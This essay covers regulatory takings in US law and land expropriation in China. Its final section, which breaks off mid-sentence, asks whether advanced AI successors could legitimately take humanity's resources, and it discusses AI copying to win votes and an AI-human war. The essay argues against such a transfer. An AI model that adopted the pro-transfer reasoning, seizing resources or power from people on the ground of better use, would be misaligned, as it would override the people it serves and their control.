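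## Regulatory takings: when restricting use amounts to taking

Johnston, Rhode Island, tried to condemn a family's 31 acres after state law had made it hard to use zoning to block the apartments the family planned to build. If the town had been free to prohibit the apartments through zoning, the family would have kept the land and still owed taxes on it, but lost the right to build the apartments. The town would probably have owed no compensation.

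Owning land usually means being free to use it, keep other people off it, rent it out and sell it. A government can remove most of the value of using the land without taking title to it. If a city condemns the house in the earlier example while apartments are lawful there, it owes the owner the $400,000 that builders would pay. If it instead rezones the street for single houses, the owner loses $150,000 and usually gets no compensation. If the city rezones in order to condemn the house later at the lower price, courts generally disregard the new restriction.

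A regulatory taking is a restriction on the use of property so severe that the law treats it as a taking and requires compensation. The owner normally has to sue to get that compensation, in a suit called inverse condemnation.

### From the coal mine to Grand Central

In 1878 a Pennsylvania coal company sold the surface of a lot but kept the right to mine all the coal under it. The buyer gave up any claim for damage from the mining. In 1921 the state banned mining that would make houses sink, and the Mahons, who by then owned the house on the lot, sued to stop the company from mining beneath it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company in *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922), in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes.

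Holmes conceded that government could hardly go on if it had to pay for every loss a change in the law causes. But he thought there must be a limit, and wrote that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking." The company valued its coal only because it could mine it at a profit, so a law that made mining impracticable had nearly the same effect as seizing the coal. The public interest in one private house was small, and a warning to move out would have kept the family safe. Holmes also objected to cities getting free support for their streets when they had chosen to buy only the surface.

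Justice Holmes did not explain how far is too far, as Spiegelman complains in *A Landmark Centennial From a Land Marked By the Past*. The Court gave a fuller answer 56 years later, in a dispute over Grand Central Terminal in New York.

The city had made the terminal a landmark in 1967. Its owner, Penn Central, then leased the space above it to a developer for an office tower of more than 50 stories. The rent would have been at least $3 million a year once the tower was finished, less $700,000 to $1 million in lost rent from shops. The city's landmarks commission refused permission, calling one design "nothing more than an aesthetic joke". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978), Justice William Brennan upheld the refusal by six votes to three. He admitted that the Court had no set formula, and named three factors that matter:

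- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the rule interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations", meaning plans that the owner had put money behind;
- the character of the government's action, since a physical invasion looks more like a taking than a program that adjusts benefits and burdens for the common good.

In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court considered the restriction's economic impact, its interference with the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. All three factors favored the city. The owner accepted that Grand Central Terminal could still earn a reasonable return, it could keep using the building as it had for 65 years, and the city had not physically occupied the property. The Landmarks Preservation Commission had rejected the owner's plans for an office tower above the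 terminal but had not ruled out a smaller one. The owner could also transfer its unused building rights to other sites nearby, at least eight of which it owned.

Losing the most profitable use of a property is therefore not a taking by itself. Brennan cited earlier cases in which owners had lost 75 percent and 87.5 percent of their property's value and received no compensation. The owner who lost 87.5 percent had a Los Angeles brickyard that the city closed because houses had grown up around it.

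### When judges skip the weighing

For a few kinds of restriction, the Court has replaced the three factors with a firmer rule. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, intending to build houses like those next door. Two years later the state banned building there to protect the shore, and a trial judge found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), Justice Scalia wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, whatever its purpose. This does not apply if the state's older law of property and nuisance already prohibited the use, because the owner never had a right to it.

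The state later bought the lots and resold them for building, which suggests it valued keeping the beach empty less when it had to pay for it.

Scalia acknowledged that an owner who loses 95 percent of a property's value may get nothing, while one who loses all of it recovers in full. Officials can therefore avoid the *Lucas* rule by leaving the land some profitable use. They can also avoid it by making a total ban temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a planning agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it planned how to keep the water clear. The owners argued that they had lost all use of their land during that time. Justice Stevens replied that land regains its value when a ban ends, so judges should normally apply the *Penn Central* factors to temporary bans. At 5 percent interest, a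 32-month delay costs the owner of a building lot about 12 percent of its value.

Courts treat physical entry much more strictly. California let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held by six votes to three that this was a taking because it took away the farmers' right to exclude outsiders. The farmers did not have to show that their land had lost value. It is odd that this counts as a taking when the closing of the brickyard did not. The best explanation is that an entry rule gives someone else part of the property, whereas the brickyard's owner lost a use that nobody else acquired. This explains why entry resembles condemnation, but it explains less well why an owner who loses seven eighths of a property's value should bear the loss alone.

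An owner's chance of compensation can therefore depend heavily on whether a court classifies a taking as regulatory or physical. That chance fell greatly when a lower court classified a federal diversion of water as regulatory, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026), a note by an advocacy group that supported the owner. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

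### Limits that the neighbors share

Governments rarely compensate owners for regulation partly because doing so more often would be impractical. Almost every rule lowers the value of something, and a government that had to find and pay everyone whose property lost value would adopt few rules, including good ones. Governments also seldom charge owners when public action, such as opening a subway station, raises the value of their land.

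A better reason is that owners often gain from the limits on their neighbors. Holmes called this "average reciprocity of advantage." His example was a law that made neighboring coal mines each leave a pillar of coal along their boundary. Both owners lost some coal, but the pillars protected each mine's workers if the other mine flooded.

Suppose a height limit on a street of 100 houses costs each owner $10,000 in lost chances to build upward and gives each $12,000 in light and views. Every owner is $2,000 better off, so the rule is a Pareto improvement. If the city compensated each owner for the $10,000 loss, it would have to raise $1 million from taxpayers, perhaps the same 100 owners.

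The argument depends on owners sharing the limits, and at Grand Central they hardly did. Brennan answered that the city had designated over 400 landmarks and 31 historic districts, and that preserving them benefited everyone, including Penn Central. Justice William Rehnquist pointed out in dissent that the city had picked those 400 landmarks from more than a million buildings. Even if preservation brought Penn Central $50,000 a year in extra trade, the company would still have lost around $2 million a year for a view that all of New York enjoys. The Takings Clause is supposed to keep a few people from carrying a burden that the public should share, and this looks like such a case.

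### A fraction of what?

To decide whether a loss is severe, a judge must compare it with the value of some larger whole. Choosing that whole is called the denominator problem. Holmes considered only the coal that the company had to leave in the ground, so the loss was total. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, wanted to compare that coal with the whole property, because an owner should not gain rights against the public by splitting land into surface and subsoil. This is a sound objection to deliberate splitting, but the property Brandeis used for comparison included a surface that the company had sold 44 years earlier.

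In *Penn Central*, the owner had lost all use of the airspace in which it wanted to build, but Brennan measured the loss against "the parcel as a whole", which was the entire city block. *Tahoe-Sierra* applied the same idea to time, treating the 32 months in which development was barred as a small part of an ownership that could last indefinitely.

In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), four siblings owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River, one with a cabin and one empty. They wanted to sell the empty lot, but a local rule treated adjoining lots with the same owner as one lot if each had too little buildable land, as theirs did. According to the appraisals before the Court, the empty lot was worth about $400,000 as a separate building site and $40,000 without the right to build. The two lots together were worth $771,000 without the rule and $698,300 with it.

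| What the judge counts as the property | Without the rule | With the rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty lot | about $400,000 | $40,000 | about 90% |
| Both lots | $771,000 | $698,300 | about 9% |

The Court treated the two lots as one property and, by five votes to three, found no taking. Justice Kennedy told judges to consider how state and local law treats the land, its physical features, and whether one part makes the other more valuable. Here the empty lot gave the cabin more privacy and room to expand. Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, did not object to the result but would ordinarily have used state-law lot lines. He worried that the government's interest in the regulation would now help determine the size of the property against which judges measure the loss. The worry is reasonable, because when judges accept a rule's merger of two lots, the loss it causes becomes a smaller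 share of the property.

### Ten small rules

Time also raises a denominator problem when restrictions arrive one after another. Suppose a lot is worth $400,000, and over 30 years a county adopts ten rules on height, trees, parking, drainage and so on. Each removes a tenth of the value that remains. After the first rule the lot is worth $360,000, after the second $324,000, and after the tenth

$400,000 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ $139,500,

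or about 35 percent of the original value. If a judge compares each rule with the value just before it, the owner never loses more than 10 percent and no single rule is likely to count as a taking. The *Lucas* rule does not help either, since taking a tenth of what is left never brings the value to zero.

Even added together, the losses might not amount to a taking. The owner has lost 65 percent, less than the uncompensated losses in Brennan's examples. It would take about 20 such rules to match the brickyard's loss.

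Reciprocity makes the total loss much smaller. If each rule costs an owner 10 percent of the property's value, but the neighbors' compliance with the same rule gives back eight of every ten dollars lost, each rule removes 2 percent, and ten of them leave about 82 percent. A judge who wanted to distinguish ordinary regulation from gradual confiscation would therefore have to ask what the owner got in return as well as how much value the property lost.

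Holmes warned that people naturally extend the exceptions to property rights "until at last private property disappears". But the leading cases give no general method for judging the combined effect of successive rules, and two islands in the Florida Keys show how much can depend on the details.

According to *Ganson v. City of Marathon, Florida*, an account by the owners' lawyers at Pacific Legal Foundation, Bamboo Key's zoning originally allowed nine homes. Officials later reduced this to one, and the owners did not object because one home suited their plans. The city of Marathon then made the island a bird rookery where people could only camp. An owner who accepts each modest restriction may have little left to defend when the last one comes. A Florida appeals court rejected the owners' *Lucas* claim in 2010, partly because they had points toward a building permit elsewhere.

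The Shands family did better with a 7.9-acre island in the same city. When Dr. R. E. Shands bought it in 1956, the zoning allowed one home per acre. In 1986, according to Keys Weekly's *Supreme Court Says No*, the county limited such islands to one home per ten acres, so none could be built on this one. The city kept the rule, refused the family a dock in 2004 and later voted 3–2 against either letting them build one house or buying the island for $3 million. In 2025 the same appeals court held that this was a taking because the family could use the island only for beekeeping and personal camping, according to the rulings reprinted in the City of Marathon's *Appendix* (2026).

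The judges disagreed about whether the family's transferable building rights should count as value left in the land. Suppose those rights are worth $100,000 and the island would be worth $3 million with homes on it. If a court counts the rights as remaining value, the city may have taken nothing and owe nothing more. If it counts them only as part payment for a taking, the city still owes $2.9 million. The majority did not count them as remaining value. Chief Judge Logue wrote in dissent that every other court to consider the issue had counted such rights that way.

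The US Supreme Court declined to hear the city's appeal on June 8, 2026, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case*. Inversecondemnation (2026), the blog of one of the family's lawyers, explains that the refusal does not endorse the Florida ruling and that a trial court must now set the compensation. The Court's 2026 decision in *Pung* and the pending *Hoffmann* case concern how much a government or company must pay for property, so neither revises the tests for regulatory takings.

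### Buying land that is already restricted

Land often changes hands while restrictions on its use are accumulating. Anthony Palazzolo wanted to build on a Rhode Island salt marsh that his company had held since 1959. The state restricted building on wetlands in 1971, and the land passed from the company to Palazzolo in 1978. The state argued that someone who acquires land already subject to a rule cannot challenge that rule.

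In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court held that buying land after a restriction takes effect does not automatically bar a takings claim. If every transfer ended the claim, a government could avoid paying for an unreasonable restriction by waiting for owners to sell or die. The usual objection is that a later buyer gets a windfall. Someone who pays $100,000 for a restricted lot that would otherwise be worth $400,000 has lost nothing and could collect $300,000. But if the claim passes with the land, bidders will pay the seller more for it, so much of the money reaches the person who bore the loss. If nobody expects the claim to succeed, bidders will pay less for it and the seller will recover less.

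Palazzolo gained little from winning the point. He valued his loss at $3.15 million, but the dry part of the land was still worth $200,000 for building, so the *Lucas* rule did not apply. A state court later rejected his remaining claim under *Penn Central*. Justice O'Connor had written separately that the date of purchase can still affect what an owner could reasonably expect. Someone who buys land after the eighth of the ten rules takes effect may therefore be able to sue but have a weak case.

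### Partial takings and changing law

Richard Epstein would remove the threshold. In *Takings* (1985), he argued that ownership consists of the rights to possess, use and dispose of property, and that a government that removes any part of these rights has taken property. It must pay for what it takes unless it is preventing a nuisance or the owner receives an equal benefit in return. The height limit on the street of 100 houses would require no payment, because the owners' gains cover their losses. The landmark rule would require payment for the lost airspace, and each of the ten rules would require payment for any loss that the benefit of the neighbors' compliance did not offset.

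This approach deals with gradual restriction and the denominator problem, since the government pays for each loss however large the rest of the property is. It would also make officials compare the cost of a rule with its benefits, as South Carolina did with Lucas's lots. But someone would have to estimate the net effect of every rule on every owner, and appraisers already disagree widely about the price of a single building. Epstein accepted that much of the modern regulatory state would fail his test. *The Constitutional Case Against Exclusionary Zoning* (Braver and Somin, 2024) applies the takings argument more narrowly, to zoning that keeps out new housing.

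Defenders of regulation answer that owners never had a right to use their land to do harm, so a ban on harmful use takes nothing from them. Brandeis argued that no one would expect a state to buy a coal field to stop its owner from releasing poisonous gas. He added that a harmless use can become dangerous as a place changes, so a right to use land cannot include a right to keep the laws that applied when it was bought. Buyers know that laws change, and the price they pay reflects this.

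This is persuasive for poisonous gas, but many conflicts have no obvious wrongdoer. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made owners cut down ornamental cedars because the trees carried a fungus that killed apples in nearby orchards. The cedars were harmless until someone planted apples. The Supreme Court let the state destroy one kind of property to save another "of greater value to the public". That is very close to a better-use argument, but Virginia did not have to compensate the owners for their standing trees, whereas New London had to pay for the property it took.

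The appeal to changing law has a similar weakness. If owners may expect only what current law allows, a government can abolish any right by giving enough notice, and no loss will ever defeat a reasonable expectation. Lower courts still disagree about whether the police power is exempt from the Takings Clause. Law360's *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split* reported that the Supreme Court declined in October 2026 to settle the question in two cases about police raids.

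## Rural land expropriation in China's urbanization

When an American city rezones a street to condemn the houses more cheaply, courts usually disregard the restriction and award the higher price. In China, by contrast, national law for decades barred villages from selling their fields for most kinds of building, let the state take the fields, and based compensation on their farm output.

*China's Urbanization and Land*, part of a 2014 study by the World Bank and a research center of China's cabinet, cites an estimate that 53 million farmers lost their land over 20 years, about 12,000 times the number of people Detroit moved out of Poletown.

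### How farmland became city land

In China, the state owns urban land and village collectives own most rural land. Since the reforms that began in 1978, collectives have contracted their fields to households, which hold the right to farm them for a fixed term, now 30 years.

The National People's Congress' *Land Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2004) let the state expropriate land "in the interest of the public" but did not define that interest. It also required construction to be on state-owned land, except for village businesses, villagers' houses and local public facilities. An outside company therefore could not build a factory on village land until the state had taken it, whether or not the public needed the factory.

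Local governments had strong reasons to take rural land. Tax reforms in the 1990s left them with less than half of government revenue, while their share of spending rose as high as 80 percent, according to the World Bank. They could keep the profits from land, and mayors' superiors judged them largely by economic growth. Local governments leased land cheaply to factories to attract jobs and future taxes, and released land for homes and shops slowly to keep its price high.

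### What one mu was worth

Under China's 2004 law, the payment for expropriated farmland was six to ten times the average value of its yearly output. The law added a resettlement subsidy, normally four to six times yearly output for each person needing resettlement, and capped the two payments combined at 30 times yearly output. Compensation for crops and buildings was additional.

Suppose a village has one mu of land per person, and each mu grows crops worth 1,500 yuan a year. The payment for one mu would normally be 15,000 to 24,000 yuan and could not exceed 45,000. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy says officials based the value on cheap crops such as rice and wheat, even where farmers might have been growing fruit or vegetables.

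Landesa (2012), a nonprofit that promotes land rights for the rural poor, found that farmers received 18,739 yuan per mu on average. The authorities received an average of 778,000 yuan per mu for the land, which went mostly to commercial projects. On those figures, farmers got about 2.4 percent of the price.

Governments charged much less for some land, as the World Bank's averages for 2012 show when converted to mu:

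| | Yuan per mu |
|---|---|
| Paid to farmers (Landesa's survey, 2011) | 18,739 |
| Received for land allocated directly to users (2012) | about 23,000 |
| Received for land sold competitively (2012) | about 620,000 |

Governments had to spend part of the gap between the first and last rows on rehousing people and putting in roads and pipes. After such costs, they kept 42 percent of their land income in 2010 and 22 percent in 2012. They often lost money on land they allocated directly, much of it to industry. The companies that got cheap sites kept the gain, as General Motors did in Detroit.

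The farmers' payment was not obviously low compared with the land's value for farming. Landesa's *China's Farmers Benefiting from Land Reform* reports that a mu rented for 290 yuan in 2010. At 5 percent interest, that rent implies a value of 5,800 yuan, less than a third of the average payment. But rent reflects only the land's contribution to farm income, not the farmer's labor. A 55-year-old farmer who loses a field also loses a job and may not find another.

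An American appraiser who applied the definition of highest and best use literally might even have reached a similar figure, because the use must be lawful and a village could not lawfully sell its fields for apartments. The price was low because the state had reserved that more valuable use for itself.

### What farmers reported

Landesa's 2011 survey with Renmin University of China and Michigan State University covered 1,791 households in 17 provinces that held about three quarters of China's rural population. In 43.1 percent of the villages, the authorities had taken land for non-farm use since the late 1990s. Farmers had received some compensation in 77.5 percent of cases. In another 9.8 percent, officials had promised money that had not arrived, and in 12.7 percent they had neither promised nor paid anything. Evictions were forcible in 17.8 percent of cases, and dissatisfied farmers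 outnumbered satisfied ones by two to one.

A separate Landesa survey in 191 townships covered programs that moved farmers off their house plots, and often off their fields too. More than half of those affected had no land left to farm. Only 21.8 percent had gained urban registration, which gives access to a city's public services, and 13.9 percent had urban social security.

### The case for the system

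The World Bank's *Urbanization and Economic Growth* reports that about half a billion people moved from the countryside to China's cities in three decades, and that real income per head rose 16-fold between 1978 and 2012. According to the World Bank's *China's urbanization challenges* (2014), half a billion people escaped poverty in large part because land was cheap, workers were plentiful and the infrastructure was good, and China avoided the slums common elsewhere. Land sales helped pay for the infrastructure. In 2010, local governments put two thirds of their spending from land profits into urban construction.

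A defender can add that the farmers did not create the value they did not receive. A rice field becomes worth 620,000 yuan because a city grew beside it and built a road to it, so the public has a good claim to the increase. American courts also leave the surplus with the taker.

This argument would be stronger if the farmers had shared in the public's gains. Only about a tenth of the profits went to agriculture and rural infrastructure, and most of the farmers in Landesa's second survey could not use urban schools or health insurance on the same terms as their new neighbors.

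The growth also does not show that farmers had to be paid so little. A China Daily article (2014) cites an estimate that they received about 2 trillion yuan less than market value over 20 years. That was 4 percent of national output in 2013, so China could probably have paid it and still built its cities. Divided among 53 million people, however, it comes to almost 38,000 yuan each, several years' income for many rural people.

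### Protest and idle land

China had more than 100,000 protests or other disturbances involving over 100 people each year, according to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the government's petitions office attributed 60 percent of mass protests to land. *The political impacts of land expropriation in China* (Sha, 2023) followed individuals from 2010 to 2018 and found that those who lost land came to trust local officials less and had more conflicts with them than those who kept their land.

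Cheap land also encouraged waste. The area of urban construction land grew by 58 percent in the decade to 2011, and about 90 percent of the new land came from farmers. By 2006 China had 6,015 industrial parks and zones, or about two per county. Industry took nearly half of the construction land added between 2005 and 2012, although it usually occupies no more than 10 to 15 percent of the land in major cities abroad. The World Bank suspects that after 2008 officials were taking land partly to borrow against it, whether or not anyone needed to build there. In Landesa's township survey, 19.5 percent of farmers said their old house plots were not in use, and 16.6 percent said the same of their old fields.

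Some of that land may have been waiting for construction, but the World Bank's *Urban China* also describes ghost towns and wasteful real estate development, which are harder to explain as delays. When land sits idle, no better use offsets the farmer's loss.

### What happened to household incomes

Despite all this, recent studies mostly find that expropriation did not make rural families poorer, at least in money. He and Pan (2026), in *When Land Expropriation Increases Income*, compared income changes in households that lost land with those in households that did not. Expropriation raised total net income by 8.7 percent and wages by 40.5 percent, as people moved into more productive jobs and used the compensation to get through the transition. Households that received more compensation gained more. He and Pan warn that these gains depended on rapid industrialization, mandatory compensation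 and investment in infrastructure, a combination rare in other countries.

The gains were uneven. *Rethinking dispossession* found that households with migrant workers did significantly better after losing land, while households without them became slightly worse off. That makes sense, because a family with a son already working in a factory has wages to fall back on and someone who knows how to find a job. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Land expropriation, household behaviors, and health outcomes*, found that compensation averaged 60 percent of a person's previous yearly income, enough to replace only about seven months' earnings for someone who could not find other work.

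*Land Expropriation, Child Schooling, and Child Housework* (2025) found that expropriation raised children's school attendance by 5.2 percentage points but also increased the housework they did at weekends.

These studies count against the view that expropriation simply impoverished farmers, but they are compatible with the protests. They compare families who lost land with families who kept it, whereas many protesters were comparing their payment with the price the government got. Higher income is also an imperfect measure of welfare when the change is forced. Suppose a farmer makes 10,000 yuan a year at home and has turned down a factory job that pays 12,000. If the state takes the field and the farmer accepts the job, the farmer's income rises by 2,000 yuan, even though the farmer preferred to keep farming for less.

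Some farmers, however, may have stayed in the village mainly to protect their claim to the land. The World Bank notes that migrants feared losing their land rights if they registered as urban residents. With secure rights, these farmers might have been able to move to better jobs without the state taking their land.

### The 2019 amendment

China amended the Land Administration Law in August 2019, with effect from January 2020. In the translation by Westlaw China (2020), the new version lists the public interests that can justify taking collective land:

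- military and diplomatic needs;
- infrastructure such as energy, transport and water projects;
- public services such as schools, hospitals and environmental protection;
- relocation to relieve poverty, and subsidized housing;
- large-scale development that a provincial or higher government has approved, within the area planned for urban construction;
- other cases that the law provides for.

The first four items resemble the traditional public uses in American law. The fifth could cover much of what local governments were already doing, including housing estates and business parks, and might well have covered New London's plan for Fort Trumbull. Like the blight exception in many American reforms, it lets a project go ahead under a different legal category. However, the project needs provincial approval and must be included in the official plans, which gives higher authorities a chance to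 refuse it.

The amendment replaced the multiples of farm output with a composite price for each area, which also takes account of location, supply and demand, and local development. Governments must update these prices at least every three years. They can still be far below what a developer would pay, and they can fall behind a rising market. Between 2013 and 2017, before the amendment, Shanghai raised its compensation rates by 40 percent while its land prices rose by 65 percent, according to the Asia Society. Even after this increase, a farmer there could receive at most 65,600 yuan per mu.

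Compensation must also preserve farmers' living standards and include contributions toward pensions and other social insurance. *From Peasants to Social Assistance Recipients* (Zeuthen 2020) found a similar practice around Chengdu, where compensation worked more like a social right than a payment for the property's value to developers. Zeuthen suggests that this may have made the process more peaceful. It would help a 55-year-old farmer who cannot find work, for whom a pension may be safer than a lump sum, but it gives farmers no share in the increase in land value.

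Officials must now publish their plans for at least 30 days and have the money available before they apply for approval. If most members of a collective think the compensation plan breaks the law, the government must hold a hearing, but the members cannot veto the taking.

Villagers have more control under a different part of the amendment, which lets a collective sell or lease the right to use some of its land directly to a company if two thirds of the members or their representatives agree. The state does not have to take the land first, so the village can compare offers or turn them all down. However, this applies only to land that official plans have set aside for industrial or commercial use, so a village still cannot sell farmland to an apartment builder.

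### The fall in land revenue

Since the amendment, the profits that drove the system have shrunk. Local governments' income from land-use rights fell to 4.15 trillion yuan in 2025, the fourth double-digit drop in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Local Gov'ts Log Double-Digit Drop in Income From Land Sales* (2026). Chinascope's *China’s Local Government Land Transfer Income Drops More Than 50 Percent* (2026) puts the decline from the 2021 peak at 52.3 percent. Chen's *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据* (2026) reports that revenue in the first ten months of 2026 fell another 25.8 percent from a year earlier, to 1.85 trillion yuan.

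The value of residential land sold in 300 cities rose 89 percent in October 2026 from a year earlier. Securities Times' *300城宅地出让金大增近9成！10月土地市场有何信号？* (2026) quotes an analyst who attributes this to a rush of land onto the market in September. Buyers paid an average of only 1.5 percent above the starting price, the lowest monthly premium in recent years. New rules are also phasing out sales of unfinished homes, which leaves developers with less cash for land. Al-Eqtisadiah's *إصلاح الإسكان في الصين يفاقم أزمة إيرادات مبيعات الأراضي* (2026) reports that in September organizers in Beijing canceled an auction worth at least $1 billion after only one developer came ready to bid.

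A county that cannot resell a field at a profit has less reason to take it, so the property slump may be protecting farmers better than the list of public interests does. That protection could disappear if prices recover. Meanwhile, counties have less money for the pensions they now owe to people whose land they take.

### The limit that mattered most

Before 2020, rural China had no clear definition of public interest, compensation was based on farm output, and local officials answered to their superiors rather than to the people losing land. In the World Bank's account of farmers' complaints, nearly 60 percent of the incidents involved housing, industrial parks or other commercial projects, many of which a strict public-use rule would have stopped. The rest involved roads, railways, airports and similar works, which such a rule would have allowed. Farmers protested these mainly because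 the payments were low and the distribution of the proceeds was opaque.

A higher price would have helped both groups, and it would have restrained officials without anyone having to judge their purposes. A county that had to pay 500,000 yuan for a mu could still take land for apartments and sell it for 620,000 if the site needed little work. But it would lose 477,000 yuan on every mu it leased to a factory for 23,000. Federal and state money covered most of Detroit's costs for Poletown, but a Chinese county would have had to raise much of this money itself.

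Low compensation therefore probably did the most damage, because it made taking land a way for governments to raise money. The main objection is that officials might have ignored a higher legal minimum too, since more than half of the complaints alleged payments below the existing one and 42 percent involved unauthorized takings. A village that can sell to someone else depends less on those officials to pay it fairly, so the right to sell directly may be the most important part of the 2019 amendment if China ever extends it to farmland.

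## What these limits would require of a transfer of humanity's resources

Some writers on artificial intelligence consider whether advanced AI systems could legitimately take humanity's resources if they could do far more with land, energy and materials than people can. A Chinese farmer who lost a field could look for other work, and most American owners could buy another house, but this transfer might leave the losers with nowhere to go.

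The argument that it would be runs as follows:

1. Successors to humanity, such as advanced AI systems, would use its resources better than humans do.
2. Better use can justify transferring property without the holder's consent.
3. So a transfer of humanity's resources to those successors would be legitimate.

Courts and legislatures have long dealt with the claim that a better use justifies taking property by force. Their limits on such takings cannot settle a moral question as large as whether to transfer humanity's resources, but they show what a justification needs besides a better use.

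### Granting that the successors would do better

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give reasons to take the claim about better use seriously. They assume that a suitably designed digital mind, running on a computer, could be conscious. Such a mind would not need a house or a car, would not fall ill or age, and might enjoy pleasures that never became dull. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of life in total. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary.

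They list fast copying as one route to that status. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that copying enlarges a population without making any member more efficient. The objection seems right, and it matters later because someone can manufacture a claim based on population size by making more copies.

"Better" here means more welfare, not the higher price that an appraiser looks for. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use a meaning closer to the appraiser's. They argue that letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue would reduce the risk of a war with humans, partly because both sides gain when a resource goes to whoever values it more or can use it better. When they discuss these gains, they cite a textbook on highest and best use.

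The most direct argument from better use to a total transfer is utilitarian. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans ought to hand over everything to super-beneficiaries that already exist, and perish if they are no longer useful. They do not endorse this view, and they point out that many duty-based theories treat giving away your own possessions as optional and giving away other people's as wrong.

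Suppose, then, that the successors would make better use of humanity's resources. Neither Shulman and Bostrom's paper nor Robin Hanson's post on AI and property law, discussed below, mentions eminent domain, so the application of takings law here is my own inference.

### The compulsory purchase of Earth

Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979) begins with a local council about to knock down Arthur Dent's house for a bypass. The same day, alien bureaucrats called Vogons arrive to demolish the Earth for a hyperspace bypass. When people protest, the Vogons reply that the plans have been on display at a planning office in Alpha Centauri for fifty years.

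In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the Vogons demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass and pay no compensation. Suppose the time the bypass saves travelers is worth more in total than everything on Earth. The demolition would then be a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, since the travelers could in theory compensate everyone. It would still fail every other test, because nobody on Earth belongs to the community that ordered the bypass or will ever use it, and it could be built elsewhere.

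The Vogons are an easy case because they are so careless. A considerate successor might publish its plans on Earth, listen to objections and offer to pay.

### Whose sovereign?

The classic defenses of eminent domain, from Grotius on, apply to a political community taking property from its own members. Dent's council fits this description because it governs the place where he lives. For the defenses to cover the successors, they would need to share a political community with humans.

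Humans and AIs might share a legal system. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Hanson argues that whether future robots have the right values matters less than whether everyone lives under a mutually acceptable law. Salib and Goldstein propose, more specifically, giving AIs the private-law rights that corporations already have. But neither arrangement gives anyone a superior right over human property. A foreign company can own land and enforce its contracts in the United States, but it cannot condemn a neighbor's field unless a legislature authorizes it.

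Full citizenship for digital minds would create a community with that power and give those minds control of it. Shulman and Bostrom note that minds that copy themselves could soon be an enormous majority, entitled by democratic principles to rewrite the property system. Hanson has a similar worry about any large group of newcomers who can vote. A majority that someone can produce by copying files is poor evidence that the minority has consented to anything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a constitution might make anyone who can duplicate themselves, human or digital, share their voting power with their duplicates.

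Human governments could not supply the missing authority by giving away what their citizens own. Justice Chase thought nobody may presume that a people let its legislature take property from A and give it to B. If he was right, it is even harder to presume that they let it give everyone's property to an outsider.

### A public that leaves out the losers

Courts assume that an owner whose property is taken belongs to the public that the project serves, though they do not require the owner to gain overall. Susette Kelo, for example, could have walked along the new riverside path if New London's plan had worked. If successors took everything and humans died out, nobody who had lost property would be among the beneficiaries, and the taking would be a transfer from A (humanity) to B (its successors).

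A defender can answer that digital minds count as well. Shulman and Bostrom adopt the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. I find that principle persuasive, and it implies that a benefit to digital minds is a real benefit, but it doesn't make them the relevant public. People in other countries have the same moral status as people in New London, yet the city would have had trouble justifying taking Kelo's house by pointing to benefits for them. Shulman and Bostrom note that states favor their own members in this way, that cosmopolitans criticize the practice, and that AI systems working as advisers or administrators might also become part of a society.

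Hawaii's land reform suggests a better argument for transferring some of humanity's resources. If a society contained millions of conscious digital minds and let them own nothing, humans would hold all the property and, like the great landowners on Oahu, could dictate terms to everyone else. Breaking up that power could well be a public purpose. But Hawaii limited each buyer to one lot, so the same reasoning would support giving digital minds a modest share, not a monopoly of their own.

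Even modest shares would require a limit on copying digital minds. Suppose a government divides $100 trillion a year equally among 10 billion people, so each gets $10,000. If 990 billion digital minds join the program, everyone gets $100, which might keep a digital mind running but would not feed a person. Shulman and Bostrom propose, among other things, requiring anyone who creates a new mind to first post a bond large enough to support it.

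### Bought, found or taken

A successor that can do much more with a field should be able to outbid the farmer. It also has a reason to prefer buying the field rather than seizing it. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and AI systems in which each side is equally likely to win and the fighting destroys 20 percent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so both would do better under any deal that gives each more than that.

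The economic case for compulsion depends on holdouts, and a buyer who wanted the whole planet would certainly meet some. But it is hard to think of a project that needs every inhabited acre. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so successors seeking energy could collect almost all of it without moving anyone. The Earth might be the most convenient place to begin, as Poletown was for General Motors, but convenience is a reason to make the owners a good offer rather than to force a transfer.

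Humans do not own the other stars, and using them would take nobody's property. It could still close off places where people's descendants might have lived, a loss that takings law does not recognize.

If digital minds needed human resources to survive, they might invoke the right of necessity that Grotius described, at least against owners whose own need was less. This could be a serious claim if a small number of digital minds were about to lose electricity. It is much weaker for a population that keeps doubling until the energy runs out, because somebody chose to create that emergency, like a builder who buys nine lots and then badly needs the tenth. The blame would fall on whoever made the newest copies, not on the copies themselves, and the makers should have to support them before anyone takes property from uninvolved owners.

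### Paying everyone from a vast surplus

Compensation is where the argument for a transfer is strongest, because a tiny fraction of what the successors produce might be enough to pay everyone. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources:

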